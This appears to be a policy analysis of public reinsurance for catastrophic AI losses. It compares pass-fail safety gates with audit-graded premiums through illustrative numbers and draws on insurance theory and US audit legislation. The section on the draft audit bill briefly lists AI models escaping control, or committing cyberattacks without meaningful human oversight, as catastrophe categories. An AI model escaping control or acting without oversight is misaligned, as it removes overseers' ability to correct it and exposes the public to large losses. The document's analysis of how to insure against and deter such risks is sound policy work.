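# Pass-fail eligibility tests and audit-graded premiums in public AI reinsurance

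## Public reinsurance for AI losses, and two ways to set the terms of access

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. An insurer that covers thousands of buildings or lawsuits pays a reinsurer to take on part of the risk, so that one year of heavy losses does not ruin it. Some losses could be too large even for reinsurers, and for a few of these a government has agreed to pay the portion above a set amount. The United States has done this for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Britain has done it for terrorism since 1993. Insurers, think tanks and AI researchers now propose something similar for very large losses from AI.

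No public reinsurance scheme exists for AI losses. A government that created one would have to decide what to require of AI developers in return for cover. It could refuse cover to any developer that fails a safety test, cover every developer but charge more to those that do badly in an audit, or combine the two. Neither approach has a track record with AI, so most of the evidence comes from proposals, draft laws and older public insurance programmes.

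### How the layers stack

Public reinsurance usually divides a large loss into layers paid by different parties. The insured party or its insurer must bear the first layer, called the retention. Above it there may be an industry pool, to which every firm in the industry contributes. The public layer is whatever the government pays above that.

The American nuclear industry has worked this way since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor operator carries a private retention. If an accident costs more than that, the whole industry pays through retrospective assessments, which are billed after the accident. The federal government backs both layers. Congress has repeatedly renewed the act, most recently to 2065.

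*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026) sets out a detailed proposal to copy this structure for AI. Gregory Allen wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, funded it, and one of the paper's four recommendations is to license such auditors. The public layer is a separate recommendation, but a scheme that relied on audits would also create work for auditors.

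The dollar figures come from an industry report of July 2026. Its 37 co-authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC, a start-up that sells AI insurance), the broker Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. They outline a private retention of roughly $500 million, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. CSIS puts less weight on the amounts than on the order, in which federal money sits above industry money and does not replace it.

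An AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to an AIUC estimate reported in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Suppose the public pool holds $20 billion, and the developer and its insurer pay the first $0.5 billion of such a loss. The pool would pay the next $20 billion and taxpayers the remaining $79.5 billion, about four-fifths of the total. The estimate is uncertain, since AIUC sells AI cover and no AI loss anywhere near that size has happened. But taxpayers would pay the remainder of any loss that exceeded the private share and the pool combined.

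Designers can also split the cost of losses above an insurer's retention. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), another Washington think tank, asked the US Treasury in May to recommend federal reinsurance for cyber losses, and it describes two common ways to split the cost. Under coinsurance, the insurer pays a small share of each claim above its retention, so it keeps a financial interest in the size of claims. Under recoupment, the government pays first and then recovers the money through a surcharge on later policies.

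The nuclear model only partly fits AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all overseen by one federal agency, and an accident happens at one known place. An AI model is built into the software of thousands of companies, and one defect could hurt many of them at once, so it is much harder to define when a loss qualifies for cover. CSIS wants the statute to specify what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the combined loss must be and which official certifies it. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which spent years in court with its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, a dispute worth about $1.4 billion. For cyber losses, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies would drop certification and start cover automatically once losses across the industry pass a set total.

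### The case for a public layer, and the case against

Supporters of public reinsurance start from what insurers are doing now. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for such exclusions this year. Insurers may not use the exclusions they obtain, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson reviewed the filings but had no data on how many insurers have adopted the standard exclusions. The largest group of insurers has taken no position, so their customers will probably learn whether they are covered only in a dispute.

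The coverage limits insurers offer are better evidence. Specialist AI policies top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. In its filing for its stock market listing in October, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It also disclosed that insurance had not fully covered the copyright settlement. Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely such an incident is, whereas the settlement shortfall has already happened.

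The more basic argument for public reinsurance is that AI losses could be correlated. Insurers rely on holding many risks that produce losses at different times, but a widely used model could cause many losses at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has described the worry as one mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Ordinary reinsurance does not help much. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies explains that in cyber insurance, companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud services, so a reinsurer is exposed to the same simultaneous losses whichever insurers it covers. Insurers respond by holding more capital for each dollar of cover, which makes policies scarcer and more expensive. A government can cover the losses in a bad year and collect the money afterwards.

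In May 2026, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Their view has some support, since several insurers began writing explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report listed by the AI governance research centre GovAI, forecasts that policies with limits in the billions will be achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

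How well this answers the case for a public layer depends on the kind of loss. For everyday failures, such as a chatbot that misquotes a price, Abraham and Sharkey look right, and nobody proposes that a government should pay for those. For extreme losses, even the GovAI paper says that new instruments will be necessary, which might include a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds or a government backstop. Cyber insurance is also a less reassuring precedent than it sounds. The market took about twenty years to mature, and US insurers still paid only about $3 billion in cyber claims in 2023, against yearly costs that the White House had put at $57 billion or more in 2016.

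A promise to cover the largest losses can change behaviour before anyone claims on it, because developers may take less care and private investors have less reason to build capacity at that level. CSIS replies to the optimists that, if they are right, the backstop never pays out and costs nothing, but that reply leaves out these effects. The July industry report, which broadly favours government involvement, makes a similar complaint about the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), the federal backstop for terrorism losses. It says that TRIA works in practice as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has weakened incentives to take care. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* instead treats TRIA as the right starting point for AI. Experience with TRIA cannot settle much of this disagreement, because no attack has ever triggered its payments.

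CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but delay launching it until a national database of AI incidents has produced some loss figures, arguing that nobody can calibrate it responsibly before then.

### Who buys the cover, and whose conduct matters

Access to a public layer should come with conditions because of two old problems in insurance, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection occurs when the seller cannot tell which customers are riskiest, and those customers are the most eager to buy. Both problems arise here because a developer knows how it tests its models and who can access the model files, while outsiders mostly do not. This gap has widened lately because developers now withhold some of their strongest models from general release, so insurers cannot use or examine them.

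Reinsurance is sold to insurers, so the developer, whose choices affect how likely a disaster is, may never sign anything with the government. Conditions can apply to either the insurer or the developer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies puts its eligibility condition on the insurer, which must share anonymised data about cyber incidents to take part. The companies it insures take on no new obligations. AIUC puts its condition on the insured company. It insures AI products only if they hold a certificate under its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. AIUC is a private insurer, but a government could demand a certificate in the same way.

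Prices work similarly. A government could charge an insurer according to the total AI risk it has taken on, and let the insurer decide how much to collect from each developer. Or the charge could depend on the audit result of the developer whose losses are covered, even if the insurer pays it.

Terms that bind only the insurer affect the developer only if the insurer passes them on, and the record in cyber insurance is poor. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market for its lessons about AI, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom on security. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies finds that cyber insurers still rely mainly on what customers report about themselves, and have not used the claims process to hold customers to those statements. Both findings support terms that apply directly to the developer.

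For the largest developers, the distinction between insurer and developer may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked into captives, insurance companies that a firm owns to insure itself. If a captive bought the public reinsurance, the insurer and the developer would belong to the same corporate group.

### A gate or a graded premium

A gate is a pass-fail safety test that decides whether a developer is eligible for the public layer. Its pass mark is the score or set of requirements a developer must meet. All developers that pass get the same terms. A developer that fails must bear its largest losses itself or find private cover for them.

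Under a graded premium, an audit grades each developer on a scale with several steps, and developers with worse results pay more for cover. No developer is shut out, and a developer pays less once its result improves.

A pass-fail gate requires a threshold in roughly the right place and an auditor who can reliably tell which side of it a developer falls on. A graded premium requires audit grades that rank developers correctly by risk, and someone then has to convert each step between grades into dollars. A misplaced gate excludes a developer that should have had cover or admits one that should not, while a bad premium schedule charges every developer the wrong amount, but each error is usually smaller. A hybrid sets a minimum gate and charges graded premiums to the developers that pass.

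The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that nobody can set prepaid premiums accurately for cyber losses without much more data, and it prefers to recoup losses afterwards in a programme's early years. The nuclear industry's shared layer also collects after the event. A scheme funded this way has no premium to grade, though it could still grade each developer's share of the later bill. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes the private market now forming for AI risk. For public cover, Trout has elsewhere proposed the opposite of recoupment, a risk-priced fee for a government indemnity.

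### Who must have an audit, and what it produces

Either design needs someone to audit developers, and developers are starting to face audits for reasons unrelated to insurance. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, according to a Reuters story carried as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews also have a January date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, but for now it has none.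 Because the auditors must be in place a month before the standards are due, early audits may have little in common. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do them.

Illinois and New York go further and require developers of the most advanced models to obtain third-party audits. CSIS points out weaknesses in both laws: auditors need no licence, they don't have to be independent of the developer, and a bad report has no legal effect. Connecticut, by contrast, will license private verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027.

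Congress has passed neither of the two proposals to require audits of AI developers. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, and again every six months. In July the sponsors introduced the audit provisions as a separate and narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It went to two House committees on 23 July, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee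 vote in September. The bill would override state audit rules such as those in New York and Illinois.

The bill would create two kinds of audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to undergo a yearly audit of whether it complies with its own published safety framework. Only a very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would have to have a licensed auditor judge whether its precautions are adequate. A reinsurer would much prefer the judgement of adequacy, because a firm could do well in the compliance audit by fully following a mediocre framework. Federal minimum requirements for the frameworks would limit this problem, but by how much depends on rules that do not exist yet.

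The June draft gives more detail on what such an audit produces. The auditor must describe its methods and anything it could not see. It must assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate against each of three kinds of catastrophe: a model that helps someone build or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and a model that escapes control. It must also list failures, deficiencies and material weaknesses and recommend corrections, and a senior auditor must sign the report. The government may order a repeat audit to check the findings.

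None of this includes a score. A pass-fail eligibility test could use the adequacy finding almost unchanged, since it is close to a pass or a fail. To set a graded premium, someone would also have to weigh a list of weaknesses and convert it into a position on a scale.

Even the adequacy finding does not suit insurance very well. Under the draft, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but a reinsurer pays for the losses and gets none of the benefits. If two models had the same chance of causing a $50 billion loss and one was far more useful, only the useful one might be acceptable under the draft, yet the public layer would expect to pay the same for both. The draft also covers too narrow a range of events. Anthropic's copyright settlement was three times the proposed $500 million retention, but it falls under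 none of the draft's three headings. A government that wanted to use these audits for reinsurance would first have to decide which losses to cover, then ask the auditors an extra question about expected losses alone.

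## How a pass-fail test and a graded premium change spending on safety

A pass-fail test affects whether a developer does enough to qualify for cover. A graded premium also affects how much more it does, because each improvement lowers its bill. The example below uses three hypothetical developers and illustrative figures to show how much this difference can matter.

### Three developers under three schemes

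Suppose the public layer covers three AI developers. Without any extra safety spending, the government expects to pay an average of $400 million a year for losses caused by the riskiest developer, $200 million for the middle one and $100 million for the least risky. For example, a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs the public layer $40 billion averages out to $400 million a year, although in most years the government would pay nothing.

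Extra safety spending lowers these expected losses. If a developer with an expected loss of B spends s more each year, both in millions of dollars, its expected loss falls to B × e<sup>−s/100</sup>, where e is about 2.718. Each $69 million of extra yearly spending therefore halves the remaining loss. The riskiest developer's first $69 million cuts its expected loss from $400 million to $200 million, and the next $69 million cuts it to $100 million. Each additional $1 million removes about 1 percent of the remaining loss, so it prevents less when that loss is smaller.

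Safety spending here means only what a developer adds because of the insurance scheme. The developer may already spend heavily to protect its reputation or its retention. A scheme's cost to society is the extra spending plus the expected losses that remain. Premiums are not included because they only move money from developers to the government.

Under a flat premium, every developer pays the same amount whatever it does. A developer that spends more on safety bears the whole cost, while the government gets the whole saving. So none of the three spends anything extra, and the total cost stays at the original $700 million of expected losses. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the United States charges essentially flat rates for its terrorism and nuclear backstops, and the terrorism programme collects them only after a loss.

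Now suppose the government offers cover only to developers that spend at least $40 million extra, and that all three want the cover enough to comply. That spending cuts each developer's expected loss by about a third, to $268 million, $134 million and $67 million. Expected losses of $469 million plus spending of $120 million total $589 million, which is $111 million less than under the flat premium.

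The pass-fail test creates a notch, a point where a small change in a score causes a jump in what a firm pays or receives. A developer gets full cover if it spends $40 million on safety but none if it spends $39 million. Spending more than $40 million earns no further reward. The riskiest developer could still cut its expected loss by about $2.7 million with its next $1 million, but it stops at $40 million because the saving would go to the government.

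Under a full graded premium, each developer pays a premium equal to its own remaining expected loss, assuming for now that an audit measures that loss exactly. Cutting the expected loss by $1 million therefore cuts the premium by $1 million. A developer keeps spending on safety until the next $1 million spent saves only $1 million in premium, which happens when its remaining expected loss is $100 million. The riskiest developer spends $139 million to reach that level, and the middle one spends $69 million. The least risky is already at that level and spends nothing. Total expected losses fall to $300 million, and the total cost, which is those losses plus safety spending, falls to $508 million.

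| Scheme | Extra spending by the riskiest, middle and least risky developer | Total extra spending | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Gate at 40 | 40, 40, 40 | 120 | 469 | 589 |
| Best single gate, at about 85 | 85, 85, 85 | 254 | 300 | 554 |
| Full graded premium | 139, 69, 0 | 208 | 300 | 508 |

*Illustrative figures, in $ million a year.*

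### Why one pass mark wastes money

The $40 million pass mark is arbitrary, and the government could choose a better one. The best single requirement in this example is about $85 million, which lowers the total to $554 million. That is still $46 million more than under the graded premium. Expected losses are $300 million in both cases, so the difference is all extra spending. A single requirement leads to this extra spending because it divides spending inefficiently among developers.

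The least risky developer must spend $85 million to cut its expected loss by $57 million, which wastes $28 million. The riskiest developer also stops at $85 million, leaving an expected loss of $171 million, although spending another $54 million would have cut that loss by $71 million. The net saving it misses accounts for $17 million of the gap. The middle developer spends close to its ideal amount and accounts for about $1 million.

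Raising the pass mark would waste more of the least risky developer's money, and lowering it would require even less of the riskiest. If all three developers had started with the same expected loss, $233 million each, the best pass-fail test would do as well as the graded premium. The graded premium's advantage therefore grows as the developers differ more. Trout cites a related result from Daniel Spulber's 1989 book on regulation, that a single legal standard of care is inefficient when firms face different costs of taking care.

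A graded premium also lets each developer find the cheapest way to lower its own expected loss, whereas a government setting a pass-fail test must itself judge how much the required spending improves safety. A government that knew everything could set a separate test for each developer, at $139 million, $69 million and zero, and get the same $508 million. In practice, the main difficulty is estimating the remaining loss, and the graded premium's advantage shrinks if audits are noisy or the premium reflects only part of a change in expected loss.

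### What the insurer has to see

The graded premium's result depends on a point from Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), which separately analyses insurers that can observe how careful a customer is and insurers that cannot. If the insurer can observe care and set the premium by it, insurance need not weaken the customer's reason to take care.

Shavell's later article *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives the example of a $1,000 safety device that cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10 percent to 7 percent, which saves $3,000 on average. A fully insured customer whose insurer can see the device buys it, because the premium falls from $10,000 to $7,000. If the insurer cannot see the device, the premium is $10,000 either way, so the customer does not buy it.

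An insurer that cannot see how careful a customer is can leave the customer with part of the loss. In the same example, a customer with only $60,000 of cover bears the other $40,000, so the device now saves that customer $1,200 on average. That is enough to justify buying it, so the insurer can charge for a 7 percent risk. A retention works the same way, but the incentive it creates is weak at the scale of a public layer. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $40 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it saves the public layer an expected $40 million a year, but it saves a developer with the $500 million retention in the July industry report only $0.5 million.

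A retention may also be unsuitable for AI. In *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory, Parra and Winter (2023) find that a deductible, which is effectively a retention, suits cases where care changes only how likely an accident is. Where care changes how bad an accident is, the best contract covers small losses in full and leaves the customer with a share of the large ones. AI developers can affect both, since testing before release lowers the odds of a disaster and the ability to shut a model down quickly limits the damage. That is a reason to make developers pay a small share of losses inside the public layer too.

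Insurers can also check precautions after a loss. Shavell notes that refusing to pay customers who skipped a stipulated precaution can restore the incentive to take care as effectively as a premium can, provided the insurer can establish the facts once a claim arrives. For a public layer, this would mean refusing to pay after a catastrophe, when victims are waiting for the money.

All of this assumes that someone can observe care at some point. Parra and Winter write that moral hazard would not be a problem if a contract could specify every precaution in every circumstance, but that real contracts never do. A car insurance policy, for example, cannot specify how closely a driver must watch the road. An auditor can confirm that an AI developer ran a dangerous-capability test or restricted access to its model files, but would find it much harder to confirm that managers would have delayed a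 release if the test had gone badly. If a premium rewards only what auditors can see, developers have a reason to spend more on those precautions and cut back on others. Parra and Winter list insurance with several kinds of care as a subject needing more research, so the theory offers little guidance on how large this problem would be.

Even when a firm's level of care can't be observed, a government has options that a private insurer lacks. *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that taxing some goods differently from others can improve on the outcome of competitive markets with moral hazard. For AI, this might mean subsidising outside testing or better security, regardless of audit results.

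A premium that rises with the amount of risky activity can discourage that activity even when auditors learn nothing about care. Shavell's examples are miles driven and oil shipped, both easier to observe than care. In a shorter article of January 2026, Trout argues that cyber insurance works partly this way. Cyber insurers rely on rough indicators such as company size and sector, and their business is profitable. An AI premium that rose with how widely a developer deployed its models would discourage some deployment, even if it did not improve precautions. A pass-fail test has no such effect, because a developer that passes can deploy as much as it likes on the same terms.

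### Would developers respond to the price?

In the example, the riskiest developer can cut its premium by $300 million a year. That is 6 percent of revenue for a company just above the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold for adequacy audits, and 0.6 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, and budgets have grown since.

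Spending $139 million to save $300 million is a good investment for any company, even if the saving is a small share of its revenue, and finance departments pursue far smaller ones. But some precautions take time. If the riskiest developer had to delay a release by two months and lost customers to rivals in the meantime, the cost could be many times $139 million, and the premium might not change its decision.

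Trout's 2025 article gives the most detailed account of why AI developers may take too little care. Trout works for the insurer AIUC, which did not fund the research. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where a firm's incentives are already distorted, because otherwise it just adds moral hazard, and finds several such distortions in AI.

The race for market share is the largest pressure on AI companies to neglect safety. Safety work that makes a product more reliable helps sell it, but work on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers. Safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has some reason to let others pay. Founders tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout cites reports of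 rushed safety evaluations and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on control of superhuman AI as evidence of neglect. Those reports date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

A graded premium should help with overconfidence, because the bill depends on the auditor's estimate of the risk and not on the founder's. It does much less about the race between developers. Trout argues that an insurer whose only tool was an accurate premium would leave that distortion untouched, since a firm would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. On this account, insurers change the outcome by setting minimum standards and paying for safety research themselves. This favours a pass-fail test, because a developer that cares more about its lead than about a few hundred million dollars may still comply with a requirement if it cannot operate without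 cover.

Insolvency is the usual justification for compulsory insurance, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and so has less reason to prevent losses beyond that. Trout concludes, to his surprise, that it is not the main distortion in AI. He finds that a sudden $20 billion liability would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though it plausibly would have bankrupted many start-ups in 2025. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers can cover, and the public layer would start about there. In a $100 billion disaster, about $80 billion might fall on that layer. Insolvency therefore matters more for the losses a public layer would pay than Trout's conclusion suggests.

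### Who would take the cover

A pass-fail test or a graded premium changes developers' behaviour only if they want the cover or have to buy it. In a voluntary scheme, the cover must be worth more to the developer than the premium plus the cost of meeting the requirements.

The cover is worth little to a company that would not have paid for the losses anyway. Shavell describes a person with $20,000 who faces a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000. Full insurance costs $10,000, of which $8,000 covers losses the person could not have paid. Many people in that position would not buy it. An AI developer may also expect a government rescue, which weakens its incentive to take care or insure, an effect called charity hazard. How much help it would get is uncertain. Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill found that such help was quite limited, although the companies did rely on the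 government's emergency response.

Suppose each of the three developers would bear only a quarter of its losses if uninsured. Staying out of the scheme would then cost them $100 million, $50 million and $25 million a year. If the government gave free cover to any developer that spent $40 million on safety, the two riskier ones would accept and the least risky would decline. Under the full graded premium, which has the lowest total cost in the table, safety spending and premium together would come to $239 million, $169 million and $100 million, so all three would decline unless the law required them to join.

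The government could give every developer the same discount without changing how much they spend on safety, because that depends on how the premium changes with spending and not on the premium's level, as Trout also notes. But the riskiest developer would need a discount of about $139 million to accept insurance. That is more than the $100 million premium it ends up owing, so the government would be paying it to be insured.

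Voluntary schemes can also lose their safest customers. If a flat premium had to cover all expected losses, each of the three developers would pay $233 million. The least risky, with an expected loss of $100 million, would leave even if it then had to pay for all of its own losses. The premium for the other two would rise to $300 million, and the middle developer would also leave. A graded premium removes this reason to leave, since each developer pays only for its own risk.

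Trout reviews evidence that cautious people sometimes buy more insurance and overconfident people less, so that the customers are safer than average. In one study of American car insurance, the drivers who agreed to let the insurer monitor them were already safer than other drivers, and they became 30 percent safer when monitored. This supports the idea that people respond to monitoring and rewards, but the drivers who most needed monitoring were the least likely to sign up. Nobody knows whether companies behave the same way. If AI developers do, a voluntary public layer might attract the careful ones and leave out the reckless.

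The largest companies have a different reason to stay out. Trout expects them to insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A voluntary scheme would have a narrow market, because the largest companies can absorb most losses and the smallest would go bankrupt before paying them. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks and prohibiting them from using their own captives to do so.

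*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares requiring firms to insure with requiring them to own enough to pay for the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance is better if insurers can observe care. Without insurance, someone with $100,000 who could cause $1 million of harm gains $100 on average by lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With a $500,000 policy whose premium reflects the improvement, they gain $500. If insurers cannot observe care, compulsory cover makes people less careful, partly because they no longer pay for the harm and partly because the premium leaves them with less to lose. A mandate with a flat premium and no safety test would therefore be a poor design for AI, and could be worse than no mandate.

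Shavell's other warning, which applies to both designs, is that any requirement excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm but who cannot afford to comply, for instance because they earn income only after they start. The best requirement may therefore be for less than full cover. In the AI example, Microsoft could easily pay for a $40 million safety test, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue could not, however valuable its models were to other people.

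## Writing the pass-fail test and deciding where to set the bar

In the three-developer example, any developer that spent an extra $40 million on safety passed the test and got cover. A government would be unwise to write the rule that way, because a developer could spend the money badly. It would want auditors to check something closer to safety itself. Whoever drafts the test must decide what the auditors examine, how their findings combine into a pass or a fail, how long a pass lasts and what a developer can do after failing.

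### What the auditors check

An insurer of an AI developer would want to know whether a thief could steal the files that make up its models. Auditors can read the developer's security policy. They can test a control, for instance by trying to open the files from an ordinary employee's account. Or they can measure a result by hiring a skilled team to attempt the theft and recording how far it gets. Reading a policy is cheap, but the developer may not follow it. Measured results come closest to the loss the government fears, but they cost more and reveal only the weaknesses the testers thought to look for.

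Even measured results are proxies for the risk of a disaster. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1 percent would take about 300 years without a disaster.

AIUC-1, the private standard that the insurer AIUC requires its customers to meet, mixes all three kinds of evidence. Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas. He notes that in safety and society, some controls depend on judgement and a company can satisfy them with documents alone. A test for extreme losses would need its strongest evidence in those two areas.

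A Connecticut law and an Ohio bill would let private verifiers propose the test. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) replaced an earlier pilot, due to start in July 2027, with a similar one that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state will approve at most five verifiers. Each applicant must list the harms it will test for, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and propose measurements and target levels. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which has not become law, would have the state attorney general license verifiers on similar terms. In a news story that the Ohio House of Representatives reposted, the bill's sponsor, Representative Ty Mathews, compared the result to a green check mark and said he expected the industry to choose the standards.

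If five verifiers each defined acceptable risk, a developer's eligibility for public reinsurance could depend on which one it hired, and developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient. A government could avoid this by setting the pass mark itself and having verifiers only measure whether developers meet it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would go further. It would let private firms take over safety assurance only gradually and with government approval, and keep the government free to act when those firms fail.

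States can also punish a verifier for passing models it should have failed. Connecticut may withdraw its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier tested for and the harm exposes a serious flaw in its methods. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke the licence after any material harm of that kind, although the bill allows a chance to fix the problem first. Ohio's rule is harsh on a careful verifier, since a model with a 1 percent chance of disaster will sometimes cause one. Neither rule would do much about extreme losses, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for decades before a catastrophe exposed it.

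### Meeting every requirement or reaching a total

A test can demand that a developer meet every requirement, or it can add up points and set a minimum total. If every requirement must be met, small errors by auditors accumulate, and a developer that meets them all may still fail. Suppose a developer meets all 50 requirements of a test, and the auditors judge each one correctly 98 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the developer passes only 36 percent of the time. With 10 requirements, it would pass 82 percent of the time.

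A total score avoids this problem but lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A developer could earn full marks for its written policies and staff training and still pass with poorly protected model files. Adding up points makes sense when safeguards can replace one another, such as two separate systems for detecting misuse, but makes little sense when one gap is enough to cause a disaster. A sensible test would therefore have a short list of requirements that every developer must meet and score the other safeguards by total points.

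A government can also test each type of risk separately. Ohio would license a verifier only for named risks, and a pass would count in court only for harm from those risks. A public layer could similarly cover a developer's cyber losses, for example, but refuse to cover losses from biological weapons until the developer passed that part of the test. Failing one part would then be less drastic, but after a disaster the government and the developer might argue over which risk had caused it.

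### The two errors, and where to put the pass mark

Suppose auditors score developers out of 100 and the pass mark is 70. Each score differs from the developer's true score by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the true one. A developer with a true score of 75 would then fail 31 percent of the time, and one with a true score of 65 would pass equally often.

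Averaging four independent audits halves the standard deviation to 5 points and cuts both error rates to 16 percent. Real audits are unlikely to be fully independent, because auditors use the same tests, read the same documents and interview the same staff. If shared mistakes accounted for half the variance in each score, four audits would cut the error rates only to 26 percent.

Raising the pass mark reduces wrong passes but increases wrong refusals. A wrong pass leaves taxpayers with a larger risk than they meant to accept and spares the developer the work of improving. A wrong refusal may leave the victims of a disaster without compensation. Suppose as many developers have a true score of 65 as 75, and the government thinks a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong refusal. The best pass mark is then about 77. A developer at 75 is twice as likely as one at 65 to score 77, so at that mark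 passing and refusing have the same expected harm.

More generally, the best mark in this example is 70 + 10 × ln(r), where r is the cost of a wrong pass divided by the cost of a wrong refusal. With four independent audits, the 10 becomes 2.5, so the best mark for the same government is only about 72, and disagreement about the costs matters less.

| | Mark 70, one audit | Mark 70, four independent audits | Mark 77, one audit |
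|---|---|---|---|
| Developer truly at 75 fails | 31% | 16% | 58% |
| Developer truly at 65 passes | 31% | 16% | 12% |
| True quality needed for a 95% chance of passing | 86 | 78 | 93 |

*Illustrative figures. Audit scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.*

The bottom row shows that noise leads some developers to exceed the minimum. A developer that stops at 70 would fail half the time, so one that badly wants cover must aim for about 86 to have a 95 percent chance of passing, or 78 with four audits. With perfectly precise audits, it could stop at the pass mark.

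Extra effort can lower or raise the total cost, depending on where the government set the requirement. If uncertainty about passing led each of the three developers to spend $60 million instead of the required $40 million, the total cost would fall from $589 million to $564 million, because the $40 million requirement was too low. At the best single requirement of $85 million, another $20 million each would raise the total from $554 million to $560 million.

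Noise has little effect on developers far from the pass mark. One more point of true quality raises the chance of passing by about 4 percentage points for a developer at 70, but by only about 0.5 for a developer at 50. The developer at 50 may decide that improving isn't worth the money, even if its improvement would prevent the most harm.

### How long a pass lasts

Fin, which sells customer service agents, says on its *AIUC-1 Certification* page that AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months as long as the certified company keeps up the quarterly testing. Zeltser warns buyers that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so they should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

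AI capabilities can change a lot during a one-year pass. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July industry report that GovAI lists, says that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year. But very short passes would multiply audit costs, and an insurer cannot easily sell a one-year policy if the developer's eligibility might run out after three months.

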